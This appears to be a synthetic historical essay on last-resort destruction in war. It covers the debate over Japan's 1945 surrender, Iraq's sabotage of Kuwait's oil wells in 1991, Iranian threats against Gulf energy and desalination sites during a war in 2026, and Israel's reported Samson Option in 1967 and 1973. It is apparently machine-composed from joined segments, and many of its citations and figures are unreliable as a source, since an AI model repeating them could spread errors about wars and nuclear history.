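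Anami had known that officers were planning a coup but had refused to back it. He killed himself early on the morning of 15 August. At noon, the radio broadcast the emperor's speech, which did not contain the word "surrender".

### What decided the matter

Historians still disagree about what made Japan surrender. The bombing of Hiroshima and the Soviet attack came within three days of each other, and nearly all the witnesses had something to protect. Many officials also burned their papers before the occupation began.

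Sadao Asada, the leading Japanese advocate of the view that the bomb was decisive, relies heavily on the emperor's conversation with Togo on 8 August. According to the foreign ministry's official history, Hirohito said that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war, and that Japan must not let bargaining for better conditions make it miss its chance to end the fighting. He said this before the Soviet Union attacked, and Asada concludes that Japan would hardly have surrendered that August without the bomb.

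Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, thinks Hirohito wanted to bargain with Moscow, because Togo had cabled there the day before to ask for a quick reply and had not approached Washington. Asada's translation instead adds "with the Allied powers" in brackets. Later evidence supports Hasegawa. The ministry's history places the conversation in the morning, but Chijiwa, in *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*, points out that the official annals of Hirohito's reign, published in 2014, put it at 4:40 p.m. By then the telegram about the Molotov meeting had arrived, and it is hard to believe that Hirohito gave up on Soviet mediation a few hours before he expected the Soviets to answer. Even so, he gave the bomb as his reason for hurrying, and Hasegawa accepts that it may have made the emperor more anxious for peace.

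Frank also considers the bomb more important than the Soviet attack, which he calls "significant but not decisive". Like Asada, he thinks Togo used the American announcement to argue for accepting the Potsdam terms at the 7 August cabinet meeting. Hasegawa replies that only the cabinet secretary, Hisatsune Sakomizu, reported such a proposal, and that Togo's own memoirs do not mention it. Frank's argument about strategy is stronger. A country that could destroy cities one by one with single aircraft might not need to invade, which would have made Ketsu-Go useless. The reasoning is sound, but the generals did not draw this conclusion and opposed the Allied terms after Hiroshima just as they had before.

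Hasegawa bases much of his case on timing. The Supreme War Council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but it met within hours of the Soviet attack. According to Suzuki's biography, only the Soviet invasion convinced the prime minister that the time had come to end the war. Asada answers that Suzuki had decided on the evening of 8 August to call for an end to the war, and he cites Sakomizu's memoirs. But Sakomizu published two versions of them, in 1964 and 1973, that give different timings. Suzuki had also probably asked for a council meeting before the invasion, so the timing is weaker evidence than Hasegawa suggests.

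The emperor's public statements do not settle whether the atomic bomb or the Soviet attack led Japan to surrender. In the broadcast he spoke of the enemy's "new and most cruel bomb" and did not mention the Soviet Union. Two days later, in a message to the armed forces, he mentioned the Soviet attack but not the bomb. Chijiwa adds that a draft of the broadcast gave the failure of third-party mediation as the reason for accepting the Allied terms, but that the final version omitted this. Hirohito and his advisers evidently gave each audience the explanation it would find easiest to accept.

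Kido said in 1950 that the atomic bombs alone could have ended the war. But he had promoted the approach to Moscow, so he had reason to play down its failure. He also wanted to protect the emperor, and the occupation was still in place.

Herbert Bix, Hirohito's biographer, focuses more on why the surrender came so late. In Burr's summary of his argument, Hirohito believed for months that Japan could get a better peace by winning one more decisive battle, and he put off surrendering until the bomb and the Soviet attack forced him to act. Bix calls Suzuki's dismissal of the Potsdam Declaration a missed opportunity. In a telegram intercepted in early August, Togo was still telling his ambassador that settling on concrete peace terms all at once was difficult.

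Hirohito's defenders reply that he could not simply command his ministers, and that an early attempt to do so might have provoked a coup. Hando (1968) takes roughly this view in *Japan's Longest Day*, writing that the emperor and most statesmen knew the war was lost but the army would not admit it. The events of 14 August show that a coup was a real danger. But in June Hirohito had convened the council and got it to agree to approach the Soviets, so he could press his ministers when he wanted to. Bix is probably right that he could have pressed harder in July, though nobody can know whether the army would have obeyed.

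The evidence on the immediate cause of the surrender favours Hasegawa for 7 and 8 August, when Japanese policy did not change, but it does not show that the Soviet attack would have been enough to end the war without the bomb. Chijiwa argues that the Soviet refusal to mediate mattered more than the invasion itself. Japan's leaders had gone on fighting because they hoped to improve their terms, either through a bloody battle on Kyushu or through Soviet mediation. The bomb made it doubtful that the Americans would need to land, and Molotov ended any hope of mediation. Yonai called the two events "God's gifts" because they gave the government an excuse to surrender before its own people turned on it.

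### Preaching national death and choosing it

A government that preaches national death can get more effort out of its troops, hide its own failures and frighten the enemy, and it keeps these gains if it later changes its mind. But actually choosing national death means losing everything the government was fighting for. Tojo waited until American soldiers came to arrest him in September before he shot himself, and he survived. Shohei Ooka, a novelist who had fought in the Philippines, compared Japan's failure to carry out the hundred million gyokusai with Admiral Kurita's decision to turn his fleet back at Leyte Gulf in 1944.

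Japan's leaders wanted to save the *kokutai*, the national polity with the emperor at its centre. Hasegawa argues that they would have sacrificed millions more people for it, and that the bombing worried them mainly because it might lead to a revolt against the throne. At the end of July, while American fire raids were killing thousands of his subjects, Hirohito was anxious about the safety of the sacred treasures that symbolised his dynasty. His motives were not especially humane, but they gave him a reason to end the war that Hitler lacked.

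Hirohito's wish to save the imperial institution does not fully explain the surrender, because Anami, Umezu and Toyoda also wanted to save it and concluded that Japan should hold out. Someone who cares about an institution will surrender only if he thinks it is more likely to survive surrender than further fighting. Hirohito came to think so after he lost confidence in his army's plans. A slightly more successful defence of Okinawa, or a more optimistic adviser, might have delayed his change of mind by months.

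After the Byrnes Note, Hirohito had some basis for hoping that the Japanese people would choose to keep the throne. But Umezu and Toyoda thought the note condemned Japan to slavery, and its vague wording delayed the decision to surrender by several days. Hasegawa thinks an explicit promise of a constitutional monarchy would have weakened the war party and perhaps ended the war on 11 or 12 August. Truman and Byrnes had feared that such a concession would only encourage the Japanese military to ask for more. That fear was reasonable given how Togo had answered his ambassador in July, although it may have been out of date by August. Even with the promise, the two sides might have failed to agree, because Hirohito had endorsed Hiranuma's broader demand on 10 August.

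Ending the war also required someone with the authority to surrender. Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes that defeat and surrender are different things, because surrender "is a political decision, requiring political will". The constitution required ministers to agree unanimously, but the emperor could break a deadlock, and army officers found it very hard to disobey him openly. After he spoke on 14 August, Anami and other senior generals signed a pledge to carry out his decision to surrender.

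The emperor's authority was weaker than it appeared. The officers who seized the palace disobeyed him while claiming to save him from bad advisers. Much therefore depended on Anami, the army minister, who disliked the decision to surrender and could have joined the plotters or resigned. His resignation on 13 August would have brought down the cabinet and left Japan, at least for some days, without a government able to accept the Allied terms.

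## Iraq's burning of Kuwait's oil wells, and Iran's threats in 2026

In early 1991, Iraqi troops wrecked about four-fifths of Kuwait's oil wells as an American-led coalition drove them out of the country, which they had invaded the previous August. Saddam Hussein did not face total defeat when he ordered the destruction, though writers often treat the fires as a beaten tyrant's revenge. He lost only Kuwait and still had his rule in Iraq to protect. Within weeks he had crushed uprisings in the country's south and north, and he stayed in power until 2003.

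### Warnings, trials and fires

Iraqi soldiers wired wells in the Minagish field with plastic explosives in the first days of the occupation, according to GulfLINK, a US Defense Department website on the war. Later in August, engineers spent a night wiring Burgan, Kuwait's largest field. On 23 September 1990, Iraq's government publicly threatened to attack oilfields across the region if the United Nations embargo began to strangle the country. In November, King Hussein of Jordan told a climate conference in Geneva that a war could set Kuwait's wells alight.

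A US Army report written before the fighting began, and released by GulfLINK (1997), described Iraq's "scorched earth" plan as defensive. It found "overwhelming evidence" that Iraqi forces would blow up wells, refineries, storage tanks and loading terminals once ordered to.

In December, the Iraqis tested explosives on six Kuwaiti wells. They had also practised on mock-ups in Iraq. Baghdad sent detailed instructions to its oilfield engineers, who supervised the troops as they packed 30 to 40 pounds (14 to 18 kg) of explosives onto each wellhead and linked the charges so that many wells would explode together.

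The coalition began bombing in the early hours of 17 January 1991, which was still 16 January in Washington. GulfLINK dates the first well fires to 16 January in its text but to 22 January in its chronology. According to the chronology, the Iraqis started at the Wafra field near the Saudi border and moved north. Few wells burned over the next month. From 19 January the Iraqis also released crude oil into the Gulf from the Sea Island terminal, until allied bombing stopped the flow a week later.

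Iraq began destroying the wells systematically in the second half of February. According to a chronology released by GulfLINK (1996), an American general said at a briefing reported on 23 February that about 140 of Kuwait's 950 wells were on fire and that the Iraqis had blown up at least 100 of them in the previous 24 hours. The coalition's ground offensive began the next day and lasted four days. The mass demolitions therefore started just before coalition troops crossed the border in force, while Iraq was negotiating a withdrawal through Moscow and President George H. W. Bush had set a deadline for it to leave.

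### How many wells burned

According to the Defense Department, the Iraqis damaged more than 750 of Kuwait's 943 wells, including 605 that they set on fire. Block's *Kuwaiti Oil Wells* gives more than 600 fires, and EBSCO's *Iraq Burns Kuwaiti Oil Wells* gives nearly 700. The highest commonly used figure is 732.

The counts differ mainly because some wrecked wells gushed oil without burning, and a count of fires excludes them. Paul Tyson, an American energy officer who helped coordinate the firefighting, remembered close to 500 wells on fire and others gushing without burning. He gave this account in an oral history published by ADST, an association of American diplomats. A spark or static electricity could ignite a gushing well a week later, so the number of fires also depended on the day of the count. The Defense Department's larger total also covers the neutral zone that Kuwait shares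 with Saudi Arabia, which other counts may leave out.

### What Saddam hoped to gain

Saddam's government never explained the sabotage. The captured Iraqi papers that GulfLINK discusses contain instructions for blowing up wells but no reasons for doing so. A hurried American translation of one paper caused a brief scare because it seemed to suggest that Iraqi troops were using the fires to spread chemical weapons. A more careful translation showed that the passage was only an instruction to wear masks against the poisonous gas that wells release naturally. The papers establish that Baghdad directed the work, which rules out a spontaneous act by angry troops. Historians have to infer Saddam's motives from the timing and the choice of targets.

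The strongest military reason for burning the wells was the smoke, which Iraqi generals believed would hamper air strikes and hide their movements, according to GulfLINK. They also believed that heat and debris would obstruct the coalition's ground forces. The smoke did help them on 25 February, when Iraqi brigades came out of it near the burning Burgan field and surprised American marines, who beat them back. But coalition aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for five weeks by then, and the Iraqis had left most of the wells unlit until most of the bombing was over, which suggests that protection from it was not their main aim. They also burst the valves on many wellheads without lighting the oil, which produced no smoke, although the escaping gas could endanger troops nearby.

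Denying oil to the enemy is a less plausible reason for the fires. The coalition had all the fuel it needed in Saudi Arabia, and could not have pumped, refined and burned Kuwaiti crude during a four-day offensive. But Saddam could deprive Kuwait of income in the years after the war. According to GulfLINK, his policy was to leave nothing of value for the coalition to recapture, and the Iraqis targeted the whole industry, including tank farms, pumping stations, refineries and export terminals.

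Iraq may also have set the fires to carry out a threat that had failed to deter the coalition. If Saddam had meant to deter any attack, Iraq should have burned the wells on the first day of the bombing. If he meant to prevent a ground invasion, it made sense to keep most of the wells intact, with the charges in place, until an invasion was certain. The wave of explosions on 22 and 23 February fits the second aim well. By then the fires could not improve his bargaining position, and may have worsened it, since Bush cited them when he announced his deadline. But a ruler who expects to stay in office, unlike a doomed one, has a reason to carry out a failed threat, because his neighbours will remember that he did so the next time he threatens them. No known Iraqi document shows that Saddam reasoned this way.

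The simplest explanation for the fires is that Saddam wanted to punish Kuwait. Before the invasion, he had accused Kuwait of pumping too much oil and driving down the price when Iraq needed the revenue to pay its debts. Block sums up his attitude as "If I can't have it, neither can you." Burning the wells could also have helped Iraq by reducing Kuwait's output, which would tend to raise oil prices. But Iraq could gain little from higher prices while the embargo stopped it from selling much oil, and its large-scale exports did not resume until the end of 1996. Saddam may have expected the embargo to end sooner.

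Saddam probably had several of these aims, and their importance may have changed during the war. Iraqi engineers laid the first charges in August 1990, when he still hoped to keep Kuwait, so the plan did not begin as revenge for losing it. By late February, the military advantages were too small to explain destruction on this scale. Punishment and the wish to ruin a rival explain more of it, but without a record of what he said, it is impossible to know how far he wanted Kuwait's suffering for its own sake.

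Acting on spite also did Saddam unusually little harm, because the damage, unlike that of Hitler's Nero Decree, fell almost entirely on foreigners. The fires brought some smoke and black rain to Iraq at the time, and Iraq had to pay compensation only later. Even a mild wish to hurt Kuwait could therefore have been enough for him to order the fires.

### January and late February compared

The five questions for recognising military denial give different answers for the January fires and the February ones.

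In January 1991, Iraq could still benefit from delay. The ground war had not begun, and Saddam hoped to inflict enough casualties to make the Americans settle. Wafra lay near the border that coalition troops would have to cross, so burning wells there might have obstructed them. The coalition did not need the oil, so the fires make more sense as an obstacle than as an attempt to deny it oil. Few wells burned, which limited the damage. But the Iraqis had a less destructive way to make smoke, because they also dug trenches and filled them with oil that they could light when needed. No known order explains the choice of wells. A commander could plausibly defend these early fires on military grounds, though the case would not be strong.

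By late February, Iraq had no hope of holding Kuwait. Smoke over the roads north might still help its army escape, but most of the damage went far beyond that purpose. The Iraqis wrecked hundreds of wells that experts thought would take years to repair, although their enemy needed only four days to win. Removing or disabling vital equipment would have been enough to stop Kuwait from pumping for a few weeks. Baghdad instead ordered permanent damage at the wellhead and, as far as the published papers show, gave no tactical reason for it. The later phase therefore does not qualify as military denial, except perhaps at the wells near troops who were still fighting.

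### Effects predicted and measured

The wells released 4 to 6 million barrels of oil a day by GulfLINK's estimate, two to three times Kuwait's output before the invasion. Before and during the war, some scientists feared that the smoke would alter the climate far beyond the Gulf. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, warned in January 1991 that soot might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. In that theory, smoke from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and blocks sunlight for months.

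The local effects were severe. John Kelly, then the US assistant secretary of state for the Near East, recalled that when he flew into Kuwait City in March, it was as dark as dusk at midday and the temperature was in the 50s Fahrenheit, while Riyadh was in the 90s. Black rain fell as far away as Damascus and Tehran. Oil and soot mixed with sand and gravel to form a hard crust over almost 5% of Kuwait.

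But the smoke did not change the world's climate. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke, American atmospheric scientists who flew through the plumes that spring, found that the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of sunlight in parts of the Gulf region. The wells produced less soot than expected, though, and the smoke was paler, stayed low and soon fell or washed out of the air. The fires added about 2% to humanity's carbon dioxide emissions at the time. Sagan later listed his forecast among his mistakes. Eleanore Raven-Hamilton, who chaired an American task force on the fires, remembered modellers adding a day or two of new data and finding that the smoke had not gone where they had predicted.

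Forecasts of the repair work were also too pessimistic. Some experts had predicted five years of firefighting, because crews had rarely dealt with more than a few burning wells at once and Iraqi land mines lay around many of the wells in Kuwait. Kuwaiti engineers repaired damaged oil pipelines and ran them backwards to bring seawater to the fires. Crews put out the first fires in early April and capped the last well on 6 November 1991. ADST puts the cost of extinguishing the fires at $1.5 billion. Peter Galbraith, a US Senate staff member who visited the oilfields, said that repairs to the country had been expected to cost $100 billion but had cost less than $10 billion.

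Iraq had to pay for the damage through a compensation commission, which the United Nations set up in 1991 and financed with a share of Iraq's oil revenue. The commission awarded Kuwait's oil company about $610 million in 1996 towards bringing the wells under control, and in 2000 it awarded the country's oil sector $14.7 billion for lost production and sales. It also awarded several countries about $5.3 billion for environmental damage. Iraq made its final payment in January 2022, 15 years after Saddam's death, bringing the total for all losses caused by the invasion to $52.4 billion.

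### The missiles that Saddam held back

In 1991 Saddam had chemical and biological weapons, which were more destructive than burning oil wells. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for such weapons, questioned officials and studied captured recordings. In its report, the chapter on Saddam's aims, *Regime Strategic Intent*, opens with his January 1991 statement that Iraqis would never lower their heads, "even if we have to destroy everybody".

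The Iraq Survey Group published a transcript of one of the recordings, of a meeting from around that time. In it, Saddam has somebody close the door, then asks whether the germ and chemical warheads and bombs are ready for the people who would use them. He adds that if his commanders no longer hear his voice, they should take the order from whoever speaks in his place. An extract from the group's report reposted by Daily Alert lists the targets for the biological weapons as Israel's cities, above all Tel Aviv; the Saudi cities of Riyadh and Jeddah; and American troops if they attacked with "unconventional forces". Saddam wanted the more persistent agents, presumably anthrax.

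In pre-delegation, a leader gives subordinates authority in advance to use a weapon if he is dead or cut off. In 1995, Iraq told UN inspectors that in 1991 its missile crews had such authority to fire chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear attack hit Baghdad. The inspectors pointed out that this did not prove Saddam meant the weapons only for retaliation. He could have ordered their use in other circumstances.

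The stated condition never arose, because nobody attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons and the coalition did not march on the city. Iraq fired about 40 missiles with conventional warheads at Israel and others at Saudi Arabia, but kept its chemical and biological warheads hidden.

Fear of retaliation is the most likely reason Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons. On 9 January 1991, James Baker, the US secretary of state, gave Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, a letter from Bush to Saddam. It threatened severe retaliation if Iraq used such weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. Baker added that if Iraq used the weapons, the Americans would aim to remove its government. Wafiq al-Samarrai, who ran Iraqi military intelligence during the war and later defected, said the warnings had deterred Iraq from using them. After his capture, Saddam told American interrogators that using the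 weapons would have discredited Iraq in the eyes of its supporters.

Bush's letter also warned Saddam against burning the wells, but he burned them anyway. He may have judged, correctly, that the Americans would overthrow him for gassing Tel Aviv but not for wrecking Kuwait's oil industry.

According to the key findings of the Iraq Survey Group's report, Saddam also came to believe that his weapons of mass destruction had deterred the coalition from going beyond the liberation of Kuwait. Bush and his advisers gave other reasons for stopping, including the limits of their UN mandate and the prospect of occupying Iraq. Saddam was probably wrong, but his belief gave him a further reason not to use the weapons, because using them would end their value as a deterrent.

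Saddam faced total defeat in March 2003. He had no usable stock of these weapons by then, but the Americans feared that he would burn his oilfields. Fewer than a dozen wells caught fire in the south, perhaps largely because coalition troops seized the fields quickly. But the military historian Kevin Woods and his colleagues, who studied captured records and interviewed Iraqi officials, reported in 2006 that Saddam expected his government to survive and wanted the oil to support it afterwards. He underestimated the danger so badly that he never thought it was time for a last resort.

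### Iran's threats in the war of 2026

Iran's leaders have threatened the Gulf's oil and gas industry much as Saddam did in 1990. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back with missiles and drones across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for roughly a fifth of the world's energy supplies. On 2 March, Qatar suspended liquefied natural gas production after Iranian strikes on energy facilities in the Gulf, according to OPB's *Israel and Iran attack gas facilities in a major escalation* (2026).

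On 18 March, Israeli forces attacked South Pars, a gas field that supplies Iranian homes with heating. Ehab and Taha (2026) reported for Reuters that Iran warned people to evacuate oil facilities in Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. Hours later, Iran hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas-processing site. The UAE intercepted further missiles and shut gas facilities. According to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026), Iran had damaged two of Qatar's 14 liquefaction units, and QatarEnergy, the state company, expected to lose about 17% of its export capacity and to need three to five years for repairs. On 19 March, an Iranian military spokesman said that the response was not over and that further attacks on Iran's energy sites would bring a much more severe response (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

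The threat broadened within days. On 22 March, after an American ultimatum about Iran's power plants, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, wrote that if the plants were attacked, energy and desalination facilities across the region would become legitimate targets and be "irreversibly destroyed". The Associated Press reported his statement in *After Trump threatens to destroy Iranian power plants* (Bernstein, Metz and Magdy, 2026). Several Gulf states get most of their drinking water from desalination plants, so destroying them would endanger civilians within days. On 30 March, Iran struck a key water and electricity site, according to an AP report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump threatens to destroy Iran's civilian infrastructure* (2026).

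Fortune (2026) reported that the United States and Iran agreed on 7 April to a two-week ceasefire that included reopening the strait, less than two hours before an American deadline for strikes on bridges and power plants. Some attacks continued the next day, according to an AP report in The Himalayan Times (2026). The ceasefire prevented a full test of Qalibaf's threat, since the Americans did not carry out the strikes that were supposed to trigger it.

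The United States and Iran signed an interim agreement in June, but by 28 June the Americans were bombing Iran again after an attack on a tanker, according to AsiaOne's *US carries out fresh strikes against Iran after tanker struck in Hormuz* (2026). On 14 July, the United States reimposed its blockade of Iranian ports, The Straits Times' *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets* (2026) reported. That month Mohammad Mokhber, an adviser to the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, said that an attack on Iran's infrastructure would lead to the complete destruction of the region's energy supply chain, according to TRT Haber's *İran*. On 8 September, Jeyaretnam's *Iran Threatens to Target U.S. Energy Assets in Gulf If U.S. Strikes* (2026) reported another threat, against American energy assets.

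On 2 December, Major General Ali Abdollahi, the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, said that if the enemy attacked Iran's electricity, gas or refineries, "we will leave no infrastructure in the region intact". Anews' *Iran warns it will target regional infrastructure if its facilities are attacked* (2026) takes the quote from IRNA, Iran's state news agency. He added that Iran would then have no need to close the strait, because nothing would be left to pass through it.

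He spoke during the heaviest fighting over the strait since the summer. *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*, by the New York Times reporters Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, cited American officials on 3 December who said Iran had hit at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed militia in Yemen, had meanwhile attacked airports and oil and gas facilities in Saudi Arabia, according to *Ιράν* (2026) in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that on 4 December Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the strait would stay closed until Iran's seven conditions were met in full, and that the American president said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government.

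### A conditional threat and a parting act

Iran's enemies can avoid the destruction Abdollahi threatens by leaving Iran's power stations, gas plants and refineries alone, so the threat can succeed without Iran firing a missile. A leader who orders destruction as he loses power offers no such choice, because nothing the enemy does will save him or the target. An Iranian order to destroy Gulf terminals would also not count as scorched earth, since Iran does not hold them.

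A regime that expects to survive also has to live with the consequences of its actions. Iranian officials privately admit that they do not want to restart an all-out war, according to Swan and colleagues, and Israeli intelligence believes that many of Iran's leaders think they have the upper hand. This fits their conduct in March, when they hit a valuable target hard after the attack on South Pars and threatened worse, but held back. They may have held back less than it seemed, because Gulf air defences shot down some of their missiles. Saddam's engineers had months to attach charges to undefended wells, whereas Iran would have to get its weapons past those defences, so Abdollahi probably promised more destruction than he could deliver.

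Iran would also lose its leverage if it carried out the whole threat. It can demand an end to the blockade in return for reopening the strait only while its neighbours have oil and gas to ship.

The condition is less clear than the wording suggests. Iran had already struck Gulf energy facilities by 2 March, more than two weeks before the Israeli attack on South Pars, and its allies were hitting Saudi facilities in the weeks before Abdollahi spoke. Iran's enemies have less reason to spare its refineries if doing so does not keep the Gulf's terminals safe.

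Leaders can end up carrying out a threat of this kind as a parting act, even if its wording never changes. According to Swan and colleagues, Israel's caretaker prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has been urging the Americans to join a campaign that would include obliterating Iran's energy infrastructure. Such a campaign would meet Abdollahi's condition. If Iran's leaders also saw it as the start of their overthrow, they would lose their main reasons to limit the retaliation.

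## Israel's reported Samson Option and other nuclear last resorts

Israel reportedly has a last resort that journalists and scholars call the Samson Option. The term usually means that Israel would use nuclear weapons if its enemies were about to destroy it. The Israeli government has never published such a plan or admitted that it has the weapons.

The name comes from the biblical Book of Judges. The Philistines capture Samson, an enormously strong Israelite, blind him and bring him to their temple to entertain the crowd. He asks God for revenge for his eyes, pushes over the pillars holding up the roof, and dies with thousands of his enemies. The name suggests vengeance by someone who has already lost, but most of the evidence about Israeli planning points to a different purpose.

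### A policy of saying nothing

Israelis call their government's nuclear policy *amimut*, or opacity, which the historian Avner Cohen describes in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *Avner Cohen's Interview* (2018). Israel has never declared a nuclear arsenal or carried out a test that other governments recognised as Israeli. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Israel has about 90 warheads, according to Mondo's *Svijet strijepi od najgoreg scenarija*.

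Israeli governments say only that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Cohen's *Crossing the Threshold* traces this formula to David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, who used it in 1962. His successor, Levi Eshkol, put it in a memorandum with the United States in March 1965. At the time it meant at least that Israel would not test, produce or possess nuclear weapons. Israel kept the wording after it acquired the weapons, and in 1969 President Nixon agreed to tolerate the arrangement.

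Opacity has a strategic purpose. Some of Israel's early leaders feared that an open arsenal would lead Arab states to build their own, and Israel was so small that it might not survive a single bomb on Tel Aviv. Censorship protects the policy at home. Cohen published his history *Israel and the Bomb* in 1998 without submitting it to the censor, and security officials later interrogated him for many hours.

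Israel has not issued a last-resort doctrine, so any wording in circulation is an outsider's reconstruction. Fakti's *The Samson Plan*, a news article from the 2026 war, calls Samson Israel's nuclear policy for existential threats but says Israel has never formally outlined it.

The American journalist Seymour Hersh made the phrase "Samson Option" famous with his 1991 book *The Samson Option*, and the Greek newspaper To Vima traces the name to that book. In testimony recorded in 1999, an Israeli officer said he had worked in 1967 on a plan code-named Shimshon, the Hebrew for Samson. Hersh's title was already well known by 1999, so the testimony is weak evidence that Israelis used the name in 1967.

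Hersh is a poor source for what Israeli leaders decided, because his most dramatic claims depend on people he did not name. Cohen is more reliable because he interviewed more than 150 people for his 1998 book, has since published testimony from named witnesses, and points out where their memories fail. But he too depends largely on elderly men recalling events from decades before, and few Israeli documents are available to check their accounts.

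### The improvised devices of 1967

In mid-May 1967, Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, on Israel's border. Egyptian fighters flew over Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona on 17 and 26 May, and Israeli leaders feared that bombers would follow. Cohen's essay in the Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six-Day War* concludes that Egypt probably planned an air attack for 27 May, which President Nasser cancelled at the last moment after American and Soviet warnings. Some Israelis were discussing temporary burial sites for tens of thousands of dead.

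Israel had never assembled a complete nuclear device until late May 1967, when its technicians put together two or three improvised ones, using the few nuclear cores they had. Munya Mardor, who ran the state weapons developer Rafael, later published a diary entry for 28 May about teams in an "assembly hall" bringing a weapon system to operational alert. On 26 May, Prime Minister Levi Eshkol had told a parliamentary committee about "a certain weapon" that other countries had in the hundreds and thousands. Neither man said the weapon was nuclear, but both statements fit what later witnesses said, so the assembly is fairly well established.

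The plan to use a device is less certain. Colonel Yitzhak Yaakov, who was in charge of weapons development for the army, described it to Cohen in 1999. By his account, he visited the assembly hall, saw a device that looked like a spider, and drafted an order to explode it in an empty part of the eastern Sinai. He and his superior took the order to the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, to sign.

Laron's *The Six Day War and the Nuclear Coup that Never Was* (2017) adds details from Yaakov's memoirs and other Hebrew sources. Two helicopters were to carry the device to a canyon near the Egyptian base at Abu Ageila while paratroopers distracted the troops camped nearby. Yaakov and Israel Dostrovsky, the head of the nuclear agency, flew out to inspect the area and found the canyon before Egyptian jets detected them. Yaakov said his team was ready on 5 June, when the war began. Israeli aircraft destroyed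 most of Egypt's air force that morning, and the plan lapsed.

Yaakov admitted that his memory had gaps. Two years before the interviews, he had written a fictional version of the story that filled them with guesses, and he may have found it hard to separate those guesses from his memories. Tzvi Tzur, an aide to Defence Minister Moshe Dayan, partly supported his account in 2001, saying he had appointed Yaakov and Dostrovsky to examine whether "something can be done, but not to do it". Yaakov was under arrest for disclosing secrets at the time, so Tzur had good reason to understate the project.

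Michael Oren, who had written a history of the war and was a government minister by 2017, rejected the story. According to The Forward's *Did Israel Have Nuclear ‘Doomsday’ Plan In Six-Day War?*, he said that thousands of declassified documents did not support a plan to explode a bomb in Sinai. But Israelis did not record nuclear matters normally, so the lack of support in declassified files does little to disprove Yaakov's story. In 1969, for example, Rabin gave a long, top-secret account of the war that mentioned his fears for Dimona only three times, in passing, although records from the crisis show that he had discussed them at length.

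That does make it less likely that Israel's leaders came close to using the device, and Cohen also doubts that they did. He thinks Shimshon was more a technical exercise than a real military plan, and that calling the episode a nuclear close call would overstate it. Laron takes the plan more seriously. He thinks a group of officers, officials and scientists wanted an open nuclear strategy and saw the crisis as a way around Prime Minister Eshkol, who had refused to allow a test. The cabinet never discussed the operation, and Yaakov did not know whether Eshkol had heard of it. Eshkol's remark to the committee suggests that he knew about the devices, but not that he knew about the canyon.

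If Yaakov's account is right, Shimshon was a plan for a warning shot, an explosion meant to frighten Egypt into stopping if Israel's army failed. Yaakov's team chose a desert because they did not want to destroy a city. The plan was still very risky, because Egyptian soldiers were camped nearby and, as Laron points out, the wind could have carried fallout across the border, a few dozen kilometres away. But Israel would have survived the explosion, unlike Samson, who died under the roof he brought down. The devices were also too crude to put on a missile or an aircraft, so Israel had no practical way to devastate Egypt's cities with them.

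### What Dayan proposed in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By the next afternoon the Israeli lines had broken on both fronts. On the morning of the attack, Dayan had been confident enough to oppose calling up all the reserves. A day later he was talking about the fall of the "Third Temple", meaning the state of Israel.

*Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War* (Cohen, 2013) uses the official minutes to reconstruct Prime Minister Golda Meir's meeting that afternoon. Dayan told her and ministers Yigal Allon and Yisrael Galili that Israel should abandon the posts it could no longer hold. He said the Arabs meant to conquer Israel and eliminate the Jews. Allon agreed, and Meir saw no reason the Arabs would stop. The minutes end at 4:20 p.m., when most of the staff left the room.

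Arnan Azaryahu, an adviser to Galili, is the only identified witness to what followed. He told Cohen in 2008 that Dayan had asked Meir to let Shalheveth Freier, the head of the atomic energy commission, begin preparing a nuclear demonstration. Preparations would take about half a day, and Dayan wanted to save that time in case Israel needed the option. Allon and Galili objected, and Meir told Dayan "to forget about it", in Laron's version. Freier had come to brief the ministers but never did.

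Meir was therefore refusing to prepare a demonstration. Dayan had not asked her to bomb Cairo or Damascus, or even to approve an explosion that day.

Azaryahu was 91 when he gave the interview and could not remember the date of the meeting, so Cohen worked it out himself. Azaryahu also placed the chief of staff in the room from the start, although the minutes show him arriving near the end. He seems to have learned what was said from Galili, who spoke to him as the ministers came out. His account is therefore second-hand, but he heard it within minutes from someone who had been there, and an extraordinary request is easier to remember than who attended.

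Nobody knows what sort of demonstration Dayan had in mind. Cohen guesses that it would have been a high-altitude explosion over empty land, shortly after dark, so that people in Cairo and Damascus would see it. An underground test would have taken too long to prepare and might not have impressed anyone. Cohen thinks Dayan was close to a breakdown and made the proposal out of despair. Laron believes Dayan exaggerated the danger to win acceptance for an open nuclear strategy, which he had long supported. Cohen's explanation seems more likely, because Dayan's despair that day is well documented and he also recommended painful retreats in the recorded part of the meeting.

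### The nuclear alert that nobody has documented

In April 1976, an unsigned *Time* article reported that Meir had ordered the arming of 13 nuclear bombs in 1973. Citing an unnamed Israeli official, Hersh wrote in 1991 that the ministers decided on 8 October 1973 to arm and target the arsenal in case of total collapse, and then used the alert to blackmail Washington into flying in weapons.

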